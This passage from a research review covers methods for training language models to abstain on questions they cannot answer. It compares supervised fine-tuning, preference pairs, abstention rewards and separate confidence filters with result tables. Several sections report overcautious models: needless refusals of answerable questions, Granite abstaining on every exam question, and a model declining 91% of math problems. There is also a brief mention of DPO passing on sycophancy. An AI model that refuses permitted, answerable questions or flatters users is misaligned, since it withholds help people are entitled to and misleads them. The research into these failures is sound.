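| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

The method worked very well for Gemma and hardly at all for Llama. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel attribute the difference to how training changed each network. Gemma changed mainly in one type of component, while Llama changed throughout.

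The models did not become much more reluctant to discuss real terms. Explicit refusals rose by at most 1.84 points, while replies that ignored the terms fell by more. However, the base models became about two points less safe. The researchers suggest that these models learned to be helpful whenever they recognized a subject, because the new examples contained no refusals of harmful requests.

### Removing what the model does not know

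*Stick to What You Know* tests a model's knowledge one claim at a time. Its main method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into claims and has another model write five questions about each claim. The base model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one. A rewriting model then removes the unknown claims, and writes a refusal if too little is left.

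The researchers applied this to 3,468 general prompts and trained Qwen3 4B on the result. They then tested it on UnknownBench, which has equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The published precision and recall imply these refusal rates:

| Questions | Unanswerable ones refused: ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite | Answerable ones refused: ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
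| False premises | 56.6% | 64.1% | 11.5% | 22.5% |
| Invented concepts | 43.9% | 66.3% | 11.7% | 26.6% |
| Real questions with a noun replaced by an invented one | 50.7% | 79.1% | 24.2% | 47.3% |

For false premises, needless refusals rose by more than correct ones. The results for invented things are better, but the model still refused almost half of the answerable questions in the last row. Some of those refusals may be sensible, because a small model could still get an answerable question wrong, and the test doesn't check whether it would have.

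On biographies of 500 people, Recall Rewrite raised the FActScore from 34.1% to 76.4%, but this version of the score treats a refusal as a perfect answer, and the model refused 252 times. Counting claims is fairer. Supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561, and unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000. Cutting the same number of claims at random would have left only about 1,640 supported ones, so the model was reasonably good at refusing where it would have made unsupported claims.

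In a further experiment, refusal examples had little effect when the other training examples taught the model to state facts it didn't know. Three versions of the training data each had 302 refusals and 1,777 ordinary answers. The model refused 214 of the 500 biography requests when it knew all the factual claims in the ordinary answers, 13 when it knew half of them, and 4 when it knew none.

### Preferring an abstention to a false answer

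Preference pairs can show a model when to abstain and when to answer. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (Kusuma, Qorib and Ng, 2026) describes pairs built from the model's own answers. After SFT, the model answers each training question ten times. If the question counts as answerable, the pairs rank the model's right answers above "I don't know". Otherwise, they rank "I don't know" above its wrong answers.

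An earlier method counted a question as unanswerable if the model got it wrong even occasionally, so it would train a model to say "I don't know" to a question it answers correctly nine times out of ten. Kusuma and colleagues tested this rule on Pythia 12B, whose pretraining data is public. They searched the data for documents that contained the answer to each question, and had Llama 3.1 8B judge whether each document was relevant. Of the questions that the rule labelled unanswerable, 94.7% had an answer in the data.

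But a model may not be able to recall a fact that appears in its pretraining data. If it gives the right answer only one time in ten, an abstention usually serves users better. The search is therefore a poor way to decide when a model should answer, though it is a good way to find out what the model had the chance to learn. The preference pairs reduce this problem, because an answerable question produces a pair only if at least one of the ten answers was right.

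The public checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B show what a large general preference data set did to abstention. *Stick to What You Know* tested them on the 500 biographies and on WildHalu, which asks about 500 varied subjects such as places, companies and software. The unsupported claims below follow from the published percentages:

| Stage | Biographies: refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | WildHalu: refused | Supported claims | Unsupported claims |
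|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 10,470 | 7 | 6,939 | 1,970 |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 6,210 | 25 | 7,566 | 2,310 |
| RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 4,520 | 29 | 7,235 | 1,980 |

DPO removed about 40% of the unsupported claims in biographies because the model refused to write about 191 more people. The biographies it did write contained almost as many unsupported claims as before, about 21 each, but nearly twice as many supported claims on average. On WildHalu, where the model seldom refused, DPO raised the number of unsupported claims by 17%.

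About half of the Olmo preference pairs contrast a large model's answer with a small model's. If the large model refused requests for obscure biographies more often than the small one, DPO could have passed that tendency on to Olmo, as it did with sycophancy, but nobody has tested this.

Training on a fixed set of preference pairs may also be a weak way to teach a model to abstain. *TruthRL* reports that on CRAG, the rate of wrong answers was 43.5% for the original model and 43.7% after ordinary DPO. Making new pairs after each round lowered the rate to 29.5% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 33.9%. Online training with no penalty for abstaining lowered it to 19.4%. *TruthRL* tested DPO only with retrieved documents, so these figures don't show how DPO affects answers from memory.

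### Rewards for abstaining

Training with a reward doesn't require labelling questions as known or unknown in advance. The trainer checks each answer, and the model learns by trial and error when abstaining brings a higher reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and r for "I don't know". By the same arithmetic as for Kang and colleagues' rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2.

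They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams, which had four ordinary options and "I don't know". The results are percentages of right, wrong and abstained:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Granite 3.3 2B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 45 / 49 / 7 | 65 / 27 / 7 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
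| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining was −0.5, a blind guess among four options earned as much on average as an abstention, and both models stopped abstaining. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, while Qwen's wrong answers fell from 27% to 10% and its right answers fell by the same amount. At 0, Qwen made as many errors as before training, and its right answers fell by about ten percentage points. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's jump from 7% to 78% abstentions is far too large to be chance.

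Granite collapsed into always abstaining because slightly more of its answers were wrong than right before training, so its average reward for answering was below zero. Abstaining every time immediately improved its reward, although abstaining only on the hard questions would have improved it more. *KARL* (2026) describes the same danger as an "abstention trap", in which a model learns to abstain before it has explored enough right answers.

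The opposite failure occurs when a model never tries abstaining. On open-ended math problems, "I don't know" made up 0.03% of Granite's replies before training. Reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. Terven and colleagues point out a related problem with methods that compare several replies to the same question. If all the replies are answers, a larger penalty for answering lowers every reward equally and has no effect on training.

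To get around this, Jha and colleagues first used SFT to teach the models to say "I don't know", either on a random 30% of the training questions or on the questions the model had got wrong. With the random labels and a reward of −0.25, Granite got 39% of the medical questions right and 40% wrong, and abstained on 21%, which is about what random refusals would produce. On the math problems, labels based on the model's own errors did worse than random ones, with 21% right and 34% wrong against 35% right and 26% wrong. The researchers attribute this to too many "I don't know" labels, because abstentions made up about 60% of replies after SFT with the error-based labels and 30% with the random ones.

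### The price of each wrong answer removed

The table below compares the results by the number of right answers lost for each wrong answer removed. The last column shows what that number would have been if the model had declined questions at random.

| Method and test | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Price | Random price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT with "I don't know" labels, Llama 3.1 8B, CRAG | 40% → 26% | 45% → 40% | 15% → 35% | 2.9 | 0.9 |
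| DPO, three rounds, same model and test, with documents | 49% → 58% | 44% → 30% | 8% → 13% | none | 1.1 |
| Abstaining is free, same model and test, no documents | 40% → 39% | 45% → 16% | 15% → 45% | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Abstaining earns 0, Granite 2B, medical exams | 45% → 15% | 49% → 6% | 7% → 78% | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Abstaining earns 0.3, Qwen3 4B, medical exams | 65% → 48% | 27% → 10% | 7% → 41% | 1.0 | 2.4 |
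| Reinforcement learning, Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | 45% → 22% | 34% → 6% | 21% → 72% | 0.85 | 1.3 |
| Separate selector, Qwen3 14B, TriviaQA | 45% → 26% | 34% → 4% | 21% → 69% | 0.64 | 1.3 |

The ratios of correct answers lost to wrong answers avoided do not rank the methods, because the models and questions differ. Random refusal has a higher ratio when the model is more accurate, because more of the answers it removes are correct. The ratios also reflect any change in the answers themselves, which is why SFT with "I don't know" labels looks worse than random refusal and why DPO with documents shows no loss of correct answers. Whether a ratio is acceptable depends on the use. At 0.64, the selector is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 0.64 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

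The price also rises as a model becomes more cautious. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) measured this by training models with different penalties for wrong answers to math problems. It then checked how a model trained without a penalty did on the problems that the others had skipped:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Problems skipped | No-penalty model right | No-penalty model wrong | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
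| 1 | 154 | 33.6% | 65.1% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 200 | 41.4% | 57.7% | 0.7 |
| 5 | 321 | 54.8% | 44.6% | 1.2 |

The no-penalty model solved 88.5% of all the problems, so the others skipped problems that were harder. With a penalty of 5, they gave up more right answers than wrong ones, but skipping was still the better choice under that penalty.

### Abstaining on other kinds of question

Training a model to abstain on one set of factual questions carries over fairly well to others. After training on CRAG alone with free abstention, Llama's wrong answers on NQ, a set of real search queries, fell from 49.2% to 30.9%, while right answers stayed at about 44%. On MuSiQue, which requires combining several facts, wrong answers fell from 64.7% to 16.0% and right answers from 10.5% to 8.2%.

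Tasks less similar to the training data show whether a model has learned to recognize when it lacks knowledge or has only learned to refuse. *TruthRL* also tested its models on GSM8K, grade-school math problems that the original model solved 83.0% of the time. The model trained by SFT with "I don't know" labels declined 91.3% of them and solved 2.4%. The one trained with free abstention declined 2.7% and solved 84.6%. The Recall Rewrite model declined 30 of 541 instruction-following tasks, mostly requests for creative writing, where there are few facts to get wrong. Training on invented terms generalized very little, raising the FActScore on biographies by less than one point.

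A prompt can also produce needless abstentions without any special training. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) tested models on logic puzzles with and without an "Unknown" option. GPT-5.4-nano solved 61.9% of the answerable puzzles without the option, but chose "Unknown" for 69.4% of them when it was available. It therefore solved at least 31% of the answerable puzzles without the option but declined to answer them with it. If the only other answers were "true" and "false", though, guessing would solve half, so some of these abstentions may reflect real doubt. The increase in abstention was larger in chat models than in base models, which suggests that later training contributes to it.

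A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish questions it can answer from those it can't. The blanket refusals of some reasoning models in Kini and colleagues' study also showed this.

### Selecting answers afterwards

Terven and colleagues compared training a model to abstain with selecting among its answers. They trained Qwen3 14B with four versions of reinforcement learning, three times each. The versions differed in how many replies they compared, how many confidence thresholds each question appeared with, and whether the penalty for an error depended on the stated threshold. The selector, described earlier, is a copy of the model trained to recognize right answers using 8,000 examples on 2,000 questions.

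On TriviaQA, the selector gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the best version of reinforcement learning, as the table above shows. None of the changes to reinforcement learning produced a consistent gain across the three repetitions. The selector also took under 40 minutes per run, compared with about two hours for reinforcement learning. But the reinforcement learning used only 504 questions, so a larger run might do better. On NQ-Open, both methods scored below a model that always abstains.

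Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, make a stronger case for a separate threshold. They split the share of released answers that are wrong into parts:

risk = r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

Here r₀ is the original model's error rate, and c is the coverage. G_ans is the net number of answers that training corrects, divided by the number released. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that were originally wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 40 answers, 32 of them wrong. The 60 it releases contain 18 errors, so the risk is 30%. If training also corrects a net six of the released answers, the risk falls to 20%, although the model is no better at choosing what to withhold.

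In tests of a model trained with free abstention, 84.3% of the answers it withheld had originally been wrong. A filter on the untrained model reached 84.6% when answering the same share of questions. The filter used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers the same question several times. The trained model's advantage therefore came from giving better answers, which fits the CRAG results above.

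This suggests a simpler recipe, which they call TAPS. A developer trains the model only to give right answers, then withholds doubtful ones with a separate confidence score. The best score overall came from a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal state. These are the average risks over three models and three sets of questions, always at the coverage of the abstention-trained model in that row:

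| Abstention training | Its own risk | Original model with probe | TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (SFT) | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL, abstaining is free | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO (reinforcement learning with adjustable rewards) | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

TAPS clearly beat R-Tuning and UCPO, but its lead over TruthRL was small. Across three sizes of abstention reward, TAPS had lower risk than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. That lead came entirely from Qwen3 8B, the only reasoning model. TruthRL was slightly better on average on the other two models.

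The main practical advantage of a separate threshold is that a hospital and a quiz app could use the same model with different levels of caution. The size of the abstention reward is at best an unreliable way to control caution. When Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, coverage changed by less than five points in eight of nine settings, but Jha and colleagues found large swings. A filter can make an abstention-trained model more cautious afterwards, but it can't recover answers the model never gave.

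Telling a model the threshold in the prompt doesn't provide this control either. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested 12 open models on 500 questions. Telling them how to abstain in the prompt raised abstentions from 20% to 91% on average. With that instruction, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstentions by less than one percentage point. Applying a threshold of 0.5 to recalibrated confidence instead let through answers to 46% of the same questions, and 71% of these were right. Kalai and colleagues' proposal to state the penalty in each prompt depends on models responding to the number, and these models hardly did.

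### When the errors are confident

The main objection to a threshold is that it misses confident errors, which preference fine-tuning can make more common. Training for accuracy can add to the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that such training often made Llama 3.1 8B's own confidence signals worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

The objection is strongest against raw output probabilities. A probe refitted after training kept most of its ability to find errors. Terven and colleagues' selector also ranked answers better than the model's own judgement did (AUROC 0.852 versus 0.779 on TriviaQA). Both methods need a set of answers marked right or wrong, and they work best on questions like those in that set. On NQ-Open, which the selector was not trained on, it released 4.3% of the answers at a threshold of 0.85, and a third of those released were wrong.

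Training a model to abstain doesn't avoid this problem, because a model with high confidence in a false answer is unlikely to abstain. After training with free abstention, Llama still answered 31% of the NQ questions wrongly. A separate filter at least lets a developer replace the confidence score or raise the threshold without retraining the model.
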